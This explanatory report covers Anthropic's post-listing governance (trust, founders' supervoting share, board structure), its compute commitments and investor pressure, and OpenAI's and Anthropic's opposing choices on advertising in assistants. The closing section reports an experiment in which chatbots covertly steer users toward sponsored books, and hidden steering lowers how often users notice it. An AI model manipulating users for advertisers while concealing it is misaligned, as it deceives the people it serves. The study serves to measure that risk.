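The charter had changed by September 2026, and the LessWrong post found no provision in it that let stockholders override the trust. Stockholders could convert the trust's Class T stock into ordinary stock, but only with supermajorities in several classes and the trust's consent. The post presumed that any way to dissolve the trust without its consent was in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October. Anthropic replaced this charter when it listed, so these terms may no longer apply. The current thresholds are in the final prospectus, under the description of capital stock.

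Well before the listing, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The change of charter left Amazon, Google and public investors with very little power to undo the trust's decisions. A conflict with the founders would be harder for the trust to win, because the outcome may depend on the employees.

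OpenAI's staff decided the outcome of its 2023 crisis without a formal vote, which suggests how such a conflict might go. Stokel-Walker uses the episode to ask who at Anthropic "actually gets to say no" when safety and commercial interests collide. Anthropic's employees have a legal role in at least some disputes, so they may not need to threaten to resign as OpenAI's staff did. They could use that role to protect popular founders from the trust, or to protect the trust from founders they no longer had confidence in. Many also have a financial interest in the company's growth, so they would be less neutral than the trustees.

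The filing also covers the possibility that someone who isn't committed to the mission gets hold of the Class T stock. The directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. That safeguard is fairly weak, since a board can satisfy a PBC's balancing duty while usually choosing profit.

### When founders leave

The Class F share depends on how many founders remain in the company that holds it, not on how much Anthropic stock they own. Lichtenberg points out that they could give away 98% of their shares and keep the controlling vote.

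| Founders remaining | Who directs the 50.1% | Who decides the three general seats |
|---|---|---|
| Seven | Any four who agree | The founders |
| Six | Any four who agree | The founders; Class A holders if the founders split three to three |
| Three | Any two who agree | The founders |
| Fewer than three, for 90 days | Nobody, because the share ends | Class A holders |

In the most extreme case, shown in the third row, two people could direct a majority of the general vote at a company worth more than $1 trillion, even if they had already given away nearly all their stock. Ordinary shareholders would not get that vote until 90 days after one of the last three left.

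Even then, investors would not control the board. The trust's Class T share has no expiry date, so the trust would still elect four of the seven directors. The board would also be divided into three groups of similar size. Directors would serve three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. If the three general seats were in different groups, an investor who wanted to replace all three directors would have to win at three annual meetings in a row. Companies once widely used staggered boards like this to discourage hostile takeovers, but most large American companies now elect every director each year.

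Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. Its choice of directors would matter more then, because no other group would have a secure block of votes. But that might be a poor time for the trustees to make their first serious decision, so it is worth watching how they use their power while the founders are still there.

### Arguments for and against the design

The main argument for the structure is that an AI lab sometimes has to give up revenue at short notice. If Anthropic delayed a model for three months after a worrying test result, it could lose customers and its share price could fall. At an ordinary listed company, angry shareholders could then elect directors who promised to release models faster. Anthropic's shareholders can't do this, and even a hostile buyer who acquired every Class A share held by the public would lose a general vote if the founders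 voted together.

In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' extra votes were meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders, and that Anthropic's leaders had never had such votes before. The filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

Extra votes for founders are common at technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. These returns may reassure investors, but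 they don't show that extra votes help, since founders with strong businesses may be better placed to demand them. The figures also don't measure whether founders use their freedom for the public's benefit.

Anthropic's structure is unusual because it also includes a trust that elects most of the board and has no stake in the company. Frazier (2026) discussed the filing with the corporate law scholar Roberto Tallarita as an experiment in corporate governance in the Lawfare podcast episode *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10*. That description fits because none of the few other companies with guardians of this kind had listed at anything like this size.

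#### The founders' power

An obvious objection is that a structure that protects Anthropic from shareholders also protects its founders. Popular AI warns that it concentrates authority in a small group whose views on safety, access and acceptable use may shape Claude for years. A customer who disagrees with those views will have almost no influence, even after buying shares.

Defenders can reply that the founders control only three seats, no founder controls them alone, and the trust can elect a majority against their wishes. This is a good answer to the worry that one founder will dominate, as Musk does at xAI. It is less convincing if the founders agree with one another and the staff trust them, because the same people could then win a dispute over the designated seat and perhaps overrule the trust.

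Anthropic's founders still face pressure from competitors, even if shareholders can't control them. According to Mowshowitz, the filing makes clear that Anthropic won't slow frontier development unilaterally and expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. Founders who believe this have a strong reason to move fast even if no investor asks them to. The voting structure lets them choose caution, but it doesn't reduce the competitive disadvantage of doing so.

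#### The trustees' expertise and willingness to act

Mowshowitz also thinks the LTBT looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' backgrounds support this. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four in office at the listing had made their careers in global health, national security, economics and physics.

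Anthropic could answer that the trustees' main job is to choose good directors, which takes judgment about people more than technical knowledge. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, and Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security. The trust put Narasimhan on the board, and Anthropic said he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry. He now serves on the board's safety and risk committee with Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft.

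That answer applies better to hiring directors than to replacing them. A trustee has to understand the danger of a model, or have an adviser who does, to decide that a director has been too lenient about it. Neither member of the safety committee is an AI researcher either, so both the trust and the committee probably depend heavily on what the founders and staff tell them. Filling the vacant trustee position with someone who has tested frontier models would be an easy improvement.

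The trust has had few public opportunities to show its independence. Its known decisions are appointments, and its recent choices for the board have all been experienced executives whom management welcomed. The trustees may still be willing to oppose the founders, and may have argued with them in private or found nothing worth opposing. But they left a seat empty for months when that seat determined who had the majority, which suggests they felt no urgency about filling it.

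#### Outside enforcement

Anthropic has never been a charity, so unlike OpenAI, it has no agreement with attorneys general. If the trustees neglect their work, users have no obvious way to make them do it. The LessWrong post adds that the trust doesn't have to make public filings about itself. The post also calls on Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which could conceivably limit how the trust chooses directors.

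The listing partly resolves this objection, because Anthropic now has to disclose far more about its governance and many more stockholders own enough stock to sue over a failure to balance the required interests. Still, those stockholders can challenge Anthropic's directors more easily than they can challenge the trustees who elected them. They would also be more likely to sue over sacrificed profit than over sacrificed safety.

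### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic has also set aside stock for public purposes. According to Lichtenberg, its Public Benefit Fund received 846.8 million Class N shares, or roughly 5% of all the stock. At the offer price of $83, the shares were worth about $70 billion, roughly half the value of the OpenAI Foundation's equity holdings at the end of 2025.

The fund doesn't change who controls Anthropic, because Class N has no general vote. The fund's value depends on the share price, so a long product delay could reduce the money available for good causes. At OpenAI, the foundation that would bear such a loss also has to weigh it when considering whether to stop a release. Anthropic's arrangement is better in this respect, because the trust that elects the directors can ignore the fund's wealth.

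The co-founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. At the offer price, each founder's 240 million shares were worth about $19.9 billion. A founder who fulfilled the pledge would give away about $15.9 billion and keep about $4 billion. Together the seven would give away about $112 billion, more than the fund holds. This would weaken their financial reason to put profit first, though $4 billion is still a large interest. They would not lose any control over the general vote, because of the Class F share.

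## How computing costs and investors create pressure for revenue

A frontier lab has to pay for computing no matter who controls it. It reserves capacity years ahead under contracts that fix much of what it will pay. It must earn that money from customers or raise it from investors, who will invest more only if they expect the business to grow. The figures Anthropic published for its stock market listing show how large these payments can become.

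### From reserved capacity to fixed payments

Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic has to reserve computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring in. Customers may go to competitors if it reserves too little, and it may not earn enough to pay for the capacity if it reserves too much. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports these remarks, along with his statement that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, a result it expects to beat about nine times in ten. Anthropic has signed several of its largest deals since then, and outsiders can't tell whether they follow the same rule.

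By 10 November 2026, Anthropic's commitments had reached $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Anthropic expects to pay $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Smaller totals in the press usually come from an earlier filing or leave something out. In October, for example, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gave at least $475 billion for cloud computing alone and as much as $750 billion with chip leases.

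Some of these commitments are firmer than others. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. But it pays only as they deliver the capacity. Anthropic is also setting up its own data centers, run by partners, with rent of $125.2 billion over five-year leases, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). A contract with SpaceX, which owns the rival lab xAI, was looser. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* reports that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either side could leave on 90 days' notice.

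Anthropic's customers have made much smaller commitments to it. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver. Anthropic has tried to close this gap by offering lower prices to businesses that commit to a minimum spend over several years. It wrote in its filing, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

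Much of the computing goes toward developing future models rather than serving current customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to answer customers' requests and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models, according to Kahn. A lab could save money by developing fewer models, but it would still owe rent on much of the capacity, and its customers could move to a competitor with a better model.

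### Can Anthropic pay?

Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million. Four quarters at that revenue would bring in about $68 billion, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due over the following twelve months. The $68 billion assumes no growth, but Anthropic's revenue had just grown by 47% in three months.

| Change in revenue each quarter | Revenue, October 2026 to September 2027 | Revenue minus the $70.7 billion due |
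|---|---|---|
| Falls 10% | $52 billion | −$18 billion |
| No change | $68 billion | −$3 billion |
| Grows 10% | $87 billion | +$16 billion |
| Grows 25% | $122 billion | +$52 billion |

Growth of less than 2% a quarter would be enough to match the payments. Anthropic would still have to cover salaries and other costs. It also counts sales through cloud companies as revenue, so part of the money in the middle column goes to those partners.

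Anthropic has plenty of cash to cover a bad year. Mowshowitz calculated from its October filing that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. The November listing and private share sale added about $117 billion after fees, bringing the total to roughly $250 billion, minus whatever Anthropic spent in between. The $18 billion gap in the table's worst case would use less than a tenth of that cash.

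Anthropic's reported losses are a poor guide to whether it can pay its bills. Its $80 billion loss in the first half of 2026 came mainly from a rise in the company's value, which increased the accounting cost of notes that investors could exchange for shares. Its cash flow over the same period was positive, at $3.9 billion. Most of the $900 billion is for capacity that suppliers have yet to deliver and that Anthropic can use to earn money, so it is not an ordinary debt.

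The longer-term position depends much more on growth. If revenue stays at $68 billion a year until the end of 2030, Anthropic would take in about $288 billion, giving it roughly $536 billion including its cash. After $451.6 billion of commitments, it would have about $85 billion left, or $20 billion a year, for staff, partners' shares of sales and everything else. It would then face another $449 billion of commitments with little or no cash. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to run out of money soon, but its commitments are sized for a much larger business than it has now.

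A lab's financial trouble would probably show well before it missed a payment. The warning signs for investors would be revenue slowing just as new computing capacity arrives, requests to delay deliveries, and borrowing from suppliers to pay those same suppliers.

### What Anthropic sold

New capital can fill a gap between revenue and payments, but investors want growth in return. Anthropic's backers invested more than $90 billion in the first five months of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). On 1 June, Anthropic submitted a confidential draft filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic (2026) said this gave it "the option to go public". A listing would let investors sell their shares and give Anthropic another source of money for infrastructure.

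Anthropic first proposed raising up to $64 billion in the listing, at $70 to $78 a share. Anthropic (2026) reported that it sold 1.1 billion shares at $83 each, raising $91.6 billion before fees. Existing shareholders sold another 23.6 million shares and kept the proceeds of about $2 billion. In a private sale at the same price, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC bought $26 billion of non-voting shares.

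Suppliers had already offered some of this money. Zinner explains that Google's purchase of about $10 billion halved the $20 billion Anthropic could later request from it. AMD's $2.5 billion likewise counted towards its earlier promise of up to $5 billion. So $12.5 billion of the $117 billion replaced future financing, though Anthropic now has the cash without having to meet the conditions of those offers.

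The sale valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Few investors would pay that price for a company they didn't expect to grow. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the shares closed at $97.17 on the first day. They fell to about $82 the following week and had passed $110 by 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). These price changes did not affect the cash Anthropic had raised, because the trades were between investors.

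### OpenAI's larger losses

OpenAI depends more on new investment. Its revenue grew almost 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion, but its adjusted operating loss also rose, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). It spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned, down from $2.50 in the second quarter. The adjusted third-quarter loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese financial site's account of *Wall Street Journal* reporting. With this pay included, the loss was $13.5 billion, nearly 24 times Anthropic's.

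The revenue gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is probably smaller than it looks. If a customer buys $100 of service through a cloud company that keeps $20, Anthropic counts $100 as revenue, while OpenAI would count only $80 on some of its partner sales. This difference can't explain the gap in losses, because Anthropic also counts the $20 as a cost.

OpenAI's growth has also been uneven. It ended September with a revenue run rate of about $50 billion. This exceeds four times its quarterly revenue because a run rate reflects only the most recent sales. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the September figure was $20 billion less than OpenAI had told investors a month earlier. The run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and EconoTimes reports that quarterly performance was nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal projections.

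OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so outsiders have no payment schedule to compare with Anthropic's. OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with Microsoft alone included $250 billion of cloud services. OpenAI buys more of its chips and servers directly, while Anthropic rents more. Buying usually requires more money at the start, but the owner then pays no rent.

OpenAI filed its own confidential draft for a listing in June 2026, when its most recent valuation was $852 billion. The filing did not commit it to selling shares, and by September it was discussing a private funding round instead. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion, but OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. The article's headline quotes the phrase "An ill-advised moment to go public". Staying private also spares a company with large losses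 from publishing quarterly accounts and having its value change daily.

The private round has been difficult too. By early November, OpenAI had reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), after first seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). On 2 December the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had extended the round, which has a target of $20 billion (Pritchard, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*). That target is less than two quarters of adjusted losses, although an operating loss isn't the same as cash spent. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November that he expected the company to be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

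### How investors exert pressure

Investors have several ways to push a lab towards revenue, and most of them don't require a vote.

| Source of pressure | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Shareholders replace directors who give up too much profit | Weak at both labs, because outside investors can't elect most of the directors |
| Milestone-based financing | Investors pay in stages as the lab or its supplier meets set conditions | Up to $20 billion from Amazon for Anthropic |
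| Supplier contracts | The lab owes fixed payments, and the supplier has remedies if it doesn't pay | At least $276 billion that Anthropic owes to Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| Employee share sales | Staff who receive shares as pay want a high price when they sell | $2.6 billion of OpenAI's pay in one quarter |
| Share price | A lower price makes new capital and pay in shares more expensive | Anthropic's move from about $82 to above $110 in a week |

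Milestone-based financing can push AI labs to install more computing or change their legal form. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion more as milestones were met, while Anthropic agreed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Amazon also offered a credit facility that opens as Amazon delivers computing capacity, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. AMD's money depends on the delivery and deployment of its chips. Anthropic therefore gains access to the credit facility and AMD's money by installing more computing, whether or not it has a safe and profitable use for it. SoftBank's condition was instead that OpenAI change its legal form.

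Employees can put pressure on a lab by leaving, so a lab that pays in shares needs its staff to believe the shares will rise in value. If the price halves, the lab has to issue twice as many shares to give an employee the same pay, or use cash. OpenAI's share-based pay equalled about a quarter of its third-quarter revenue, so replacing even half of it with cash would be expensive. But employees are also the investors most likely to know about a safety problem, and some might accept a lower share price to fix it.

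The share price similarly affects the next sale of shares. To raise $50 billion at $110 a share, Anthropic would have to sell about 455 million shares, or roughly 2.5% of the company. At $55, it would have to sell twice as many. Anthropic has enough cash to wait for a better price, whereas OpenAI has had to negotiate a valuation while losing money.

### Suppliers as shareholders

Google supplies Anthropic with chips and cloud capacity, owns a large non-voting stake in the company, and can provide another $10 billion in conditional financing. It is also an Anthropic customer, and its Gemini models compete with Claude.

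Suppliers can influence a lab whether or not they own shares in it. Anthropic warned in its filing that Google, Amazon and Microsoft could put their own computing needs first when capacity is scarce, and might learn enough about its business to "inform their competitive strategies". Broadcom supplies computing equipment and could lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to help pay for it, compared with the roughly $1 billion of shares it bought in November. If Anthropic needed to renegotiate, Broadcom would have far more influence as a lender than as a shareholder.

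Suppose Anthropic wanted to hold back a profitable model for safety reasons and asked a supplier to delay six months of deliveries. The supplier could agree, demand a higher price, or insist on payment under the contract. Even if the supplier said nothing about the safety decision, the cost to Anthropic of being refused a delay could still enter its discussion of whether to release the model.

Suppliers have reasons not to pressure Anthropic too hard, since they have invested in data centers and chips for it and would lose a very large customer if it failed. Anthropic has also built software that moves work between several kinds of chips and clouds, which makes it less dependent on any one supplier. Contract rights alone therefore don't prove that a supplier has influenced a product. Better evidence would be a refusal to release financing, a contract change soon after a product decision,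 or records of a supplier asking for the decision. Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI are stronger evidence because they openly restricted which clouds could sell OpenAI's API.

### Does a listing weaken the mission?

Critics of the listing can point out that investors paid a price of 22 times revenue, so even steady growth might disappoint them, and every employee and customer would see the shares fall. Mowshowitz thinks the filing already reflects this pressure. He argues that Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal company. But a prospectus is written to sell shares and meet legal requirements, so its tone is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do in a crisis.

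Amodei presented the listing differently, contrasting paying little attention to safety with being "obsessed with safety" before he rang the opening bell, Inquisitr reports. The practical case for his view is that Anthropic's outside shareholders can't replace the board over a delay, and the company has enough cash to afford one. If Anthropic held back a model and lost a fifth of its revenue for six months, that would cost it about $7 billion, less than 3% of its cash. The same percentage loss would cost OpenAI about $5 billion, a quarter of the funding round it was still trying to complete.

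The listing may have reduced one form of pressure by turning some of the suppliers' conditional financing into cash. Anthropic had made most of its computing commitments before it listed. If it had stayed private, it would still have had to pay for them, using money from customers, lenders or private investors with their own demands.

With this cash, Anthropic could hold back one model for months without endangering its finances. But if it held back several, or kept its best models off the market for years, it would still owe hundreds of billions of dollars for computing capacity it had reserved because it expected to sell much more. The founders can outvote shareholders who object to slower releases, but they would need their suppliers' agreement to change the payments.

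## Consumer products: subscriptions and advertising

OpenAI and Anthropic both need revenue to pay for computing, but they have made opposite choices about ads in their assistants. OpenAI has run ads in the cheaper versions of ChatGPT since February 2026, the same month Anthropic promised to keep Claude ad-free. Both companies are public benefit corporations, so legal form alone can't explain the difference.

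### What each source of revenue rewards

A company can earn money from a mass-market assistant in at least five ways, and each gives it a different reason to change the product.

| Source of revenue | What earns the company more | How this can conflict with users' interests |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | People who keep paying | Tight limits on the free version; obstacles to cancelling |
| Advertising | More views, clicks or purchases, depending on how advertisers pay | Longer conversations; answers that favour advertisers |
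| Shopping commissions | Completed purchases at shops that pay the fee | Advice to buy something when the user needs nothing |
| Media apps | Time spent watching and posting | Compulsive use |
| Devices | Hardware sales, and owners who stay with the company's services | Difficulty in switching to another assistant |

A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in the same revenue whether they ask ten questions or a thousand, but costs much less to serve if they ask ten. A flat fee therefore gives the company little reason to prolong a conversation, as long as the subscriber stays. If every answer carried an ad and advertisers paid by the view, a user who asked a thousand questions would bring in a hundred times as much ad revenue as one who asked ten.

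### How advertising entered ChatGPT

In 2024 Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and advertising a "last resort" as a business model. When he confirmed in January 2026 that ads were planned, he cited the immense cost of running AI systems and the need to serve people who prefer not to pay, according to Storyboard18, an Indian marketing news site.

The plan had nearly slipped. On 2 December 2025 OpenAI issued an internal "code red", which told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT itself and postponed advertising along with several other projects, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. About six weeks later, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced that ads would appear below answers on two tiers: Free, and Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States.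 The more expensive Plus and Pro subscriptions and the business tiers would have none. The announcement set out five principles:

- **Mission alignment.** Advertising supports OpenAI's mission and makes AI more accessible.
- **Answer independence.** Ads do not influence answers. OpenAI labels them and keeps them separate.
- **Conversation privacy.** OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
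- **Choice and control.** Users can turn off personalization and clear the data behind their ads. OpenAI will always offer some way to avoid ads, including a paid tier without them.
- **Long-term value.** OpenAI does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

Some of these promises are narrower than they appear. OpenAI guaranteed one ad-free paid tier but didn't promise to keep ads off every tier that is now free of them. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that this left room for ads on other paid plans. The launch post, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), says that answers will "always" remain independent, but it promises only for the test period to keep ads away from topics such as health, mental health and politics, and from users who are under 18 or whom OpenAI predicts to be.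 All five principles are company policy, which OpenAI can rewrite. The rule requiring its directors to consider only the mission in safety decisions probably doesn't cover advertising.

The test began on 9 February 2026 with logged-in adults in the United States. OpenAI chose each ad by comparing advertisers' submissions with the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's earlier reactions to ads. Somebody planning a dinner might see an ad for grocery delivery. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that by October, OpenAI was using a customized language model to work out what a user wanted over several messages, run an auction among advertisers and place the winning ad. Under OpenAI's principles, ads must not affect ChatGPT's answers.

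The way advertisers pay has changed too. OpenAI first sold ads by the number of views. In May, OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* announced that businesses could buy ads themselves and bid for clicks. Quartz (2026) reported that payment for actions such as purchases would follow. It also reported that Asad Awan, who leads OpenAI's advertising business, said paid placements did not affect how the core model works. By the end of August, most campaigns used bids for clicks or bids that OpenAI's system optimizes for outcomes.

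This makes answer independence more valuable to users and more expensive for OpenAI to keep. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT what to do about worn boots. If a shoe company pays for each ad view, OpenAI earns the same whether ChatGPT suggests a cobbler or a new pair. If the company pays only when someone buys, OpenAI may lose revenue when ChatGPT suggests a cobbler.

OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that more than 100,000 advertisers use the platform, up from 20,000 in late August, and that ads run in 83 countries. Results for advertisers are less clear. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that, days before OpenAI announced its first revenue milestone, advertising agencies were writing on LinkedIn that their ChatGPT ads did not perform. OpenAI cited an online shop whose ads had brought in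 three times what they cost over 28 days. One shop and some agencies are weak evidence of how well the ads work for 100,000 advertisers. But if the complaints are common, OpenAI will be under pressure to make its ads more prominent or more persuasive.

### What $3 billion a year amounts to

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the run rate of ChatGPT's advertising at $1 billion on 31 August. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said it was $2 billion before the holiday shopping season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, 30 November (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026).

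Advertisers spend unusually heavily around Cyber Monday, so the last figure may not hold, and January's will be a better guide. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, notes that companies sometimes calculate a run rate from a single day, and that OpenAI would not explain its method. A run rate of $2 billion means about $5.5 million of ads a day, and $3 billion means about $8.2 million. If OpenAI used only one day, an extra $2.7 million on the busiest online shopping day of the year would account for the whole increase.

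Even $3 billion is small for a product of this size. Across a billion weekly users, it comes to $3 each a year. OpenAI would earn the same amount if 12.5 million of those people, 1.25% of the total, paid $20 a month for Plus, or if about 31 million subscribed to Go. Advertising makes up roughly 6% of OpenAI's total run rate of about $50 billion, and it would cover a fifteenth of the $45 billion in cash that OpenAI reportedly expects to use up this year.

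A company might still want both ads and subscriptions, because ads earn revenue from people who won't subscribe. Most free users won't pay $20 a month at any quality of service, and many live in countries where that is a large sum. Advertising revenue also rises with use, as computing costs do, whereas a flat subscription loses money on the heaviest users. The $3 average could grow considerably, since the ad business is less than a year old and OpenAI says it will add formats and markets.

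Ads can also help sell subscriptions. A free user who upgrades to Plus replaces $3 of advertising revenue with $240 in fees, so if ads persuade one free user in 80 to upgrade, those upgrades bring in as much as the ads themselves. OpenAI already lets free users choose between seeing ads and getting fewer messages a day. The revenue from upgrades gives OpenAI a reason to make the free version slightly annoying, but not so annoying that people leave for Google's or Anthropic's assistant before they pay.

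Subscriptions and advertising also compete for the same users. The people who can most easily afford Plus are the ones advertisers most want to reach, and each one who upgrades stops seeing ads. This gives OpenAI a commercial reason to put ads on more of its paid tiers, as it already does with Go.

### Anthropic's commitment to keep Claude free of ads

On 4 February 2026, five days before OpenAI began testing ads, Anthropic announced that Claude would carry none. It ruled out sponsored links beside conversations, answers influenced by advertisers, and product placements that users had not asked for.

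Anthropic gave two main reasons for keeping ads out of Claude. The first was that people tell an assistant about private and sensitive matters, where an ad would be out of place. The second was that advertising would give Anthropic a reason to change Claude's behaviour, even if the ads stayed separate from the answers. In its example, when a person mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant without ads can explore the likely causes, such as stress or habits, while one that depends on ads has a reason to look for a chance to sell something. Anthropic also argued that ads reward time spent in the app, although the most useful conversation may be short.

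A Super Bowl campaign made the same case by showing assistants that interrupted personal advice to promote a product. Altman called it dishonest because OpenAI's principles forbid such ads. He also defended advertising as a way to pay for free access. He said more people in Texas used ChatGPT for free than used Claude in the whole United States, and described Anthropic's product as an expensive one for rich people.

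Altman's complaint about the campaign was fair at the time, since the announced ads would be labeled and appear below the answer. But it doesn't address Anthropic's second reason, which concerns what a company will want once it depends on ads. The argument about access has some merit, because someone who can't afford a subscription is better off with ads than with no assistant, and OpenAI says ads let it offer fewer limits on free use. But at $3 a year, ads pay for only a small part of what OpenAI spends, and Claude has a free version without ads.

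The promise was also much cheaper for Anthropic to make, since most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay according to use. If Claude had 100 million weekly users and earned $3 a year from each, ads would bring in $300 million, less than half a percent of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Ads could also worry these businesses. The decision fit both Anthropic's values and its commercial interests, so it is little evidence of what Anthropic would do if they conflicted.

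Anthropic said that if it ever had to revisit the policy, it would be open about its reasons. It also wants Claude to handle purchases and bookings when a user asks. A shop could pay Anthropic a commission on those, which would create some of the same temptation as an ad.

Ordinary corporations have put ads in their AI assistants, as OpenAI has. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) covers ads in ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, and the assistants of Google and Meta. Companies with very large numbers of free users have tended to adopt ads, whatever their legal form.

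### OpenAI's other consumer products

In March 2026, while its ads pilot was preparing to expand abroad, OpenAI dropped or cut back three other consumer plans.

The best known was Sora, an app with a feed of short AI-generated videos, which OpenAI had launched in September 2025. OpenAI announced the closure on 24 March. Video takes far more computing power than text, and OpenAI wanted the capacity for coding and business products. It redirected the research team towards simulating the physical world, which could help train robots. The closure also ended a deal under which Disney was to license characters to Sora and invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

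Altman said in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from that December. OpenAI postponed the feature more than once, and in March the *Financial Times* reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely after objections from staff and investors. OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of sexual conversations and emotional attachment first.

In September 2025, OpenAI launched an in-chat checkout that let people buy products without leaving ChatGPT, and it charged shops a fee on each sale. OpenAI concluded that the first version wasn't flexible enough, so it let merchants use their own checkouts instead and focused on helping people find products. Advertising suits that purpose better than commissions do, because OpenAI can charge a shop for a click even if the sale happens elsewhere.

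OpenAI kept its hardware project through these cuts. In 2025 it bought io, a start-up co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, in a deal worth about $6.5 billion. It told a court in February 2026 that its first device would not reach customers before the end of February 2027. Its own device would make OpenAI less dependent on phones and app stores controlled by Apple and Google, which also offer assistants.

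Cost and competition for computing explain most of this pattern. Sora used a great deal of computing and earned little, whereas an ad adds very little to the cost of an answer OpenAI was already going to produce. The adult feature is the only case in which possible harm to users was a stated reason for stopping. Investors also objected to it, so it isn't clear that OpenAI gave up money it expected to make.

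### Experiments with ads in answers

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the most informative experiment to date on what happens if a company breaks the principle of answer independence. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose one book from a catalog of about 5,500, and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Each participant used either a search page or a chatbot based on one of five frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

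| Version | Treatment of sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Near the top of the results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | First in the row of suggestions, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | The model tries to steer people towards them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with disclosure | The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
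| Chat, hidden persuasion | The model steers people and conceals it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were in fact sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero. By chance, about 20% of participants would have chosen a sponsored book.

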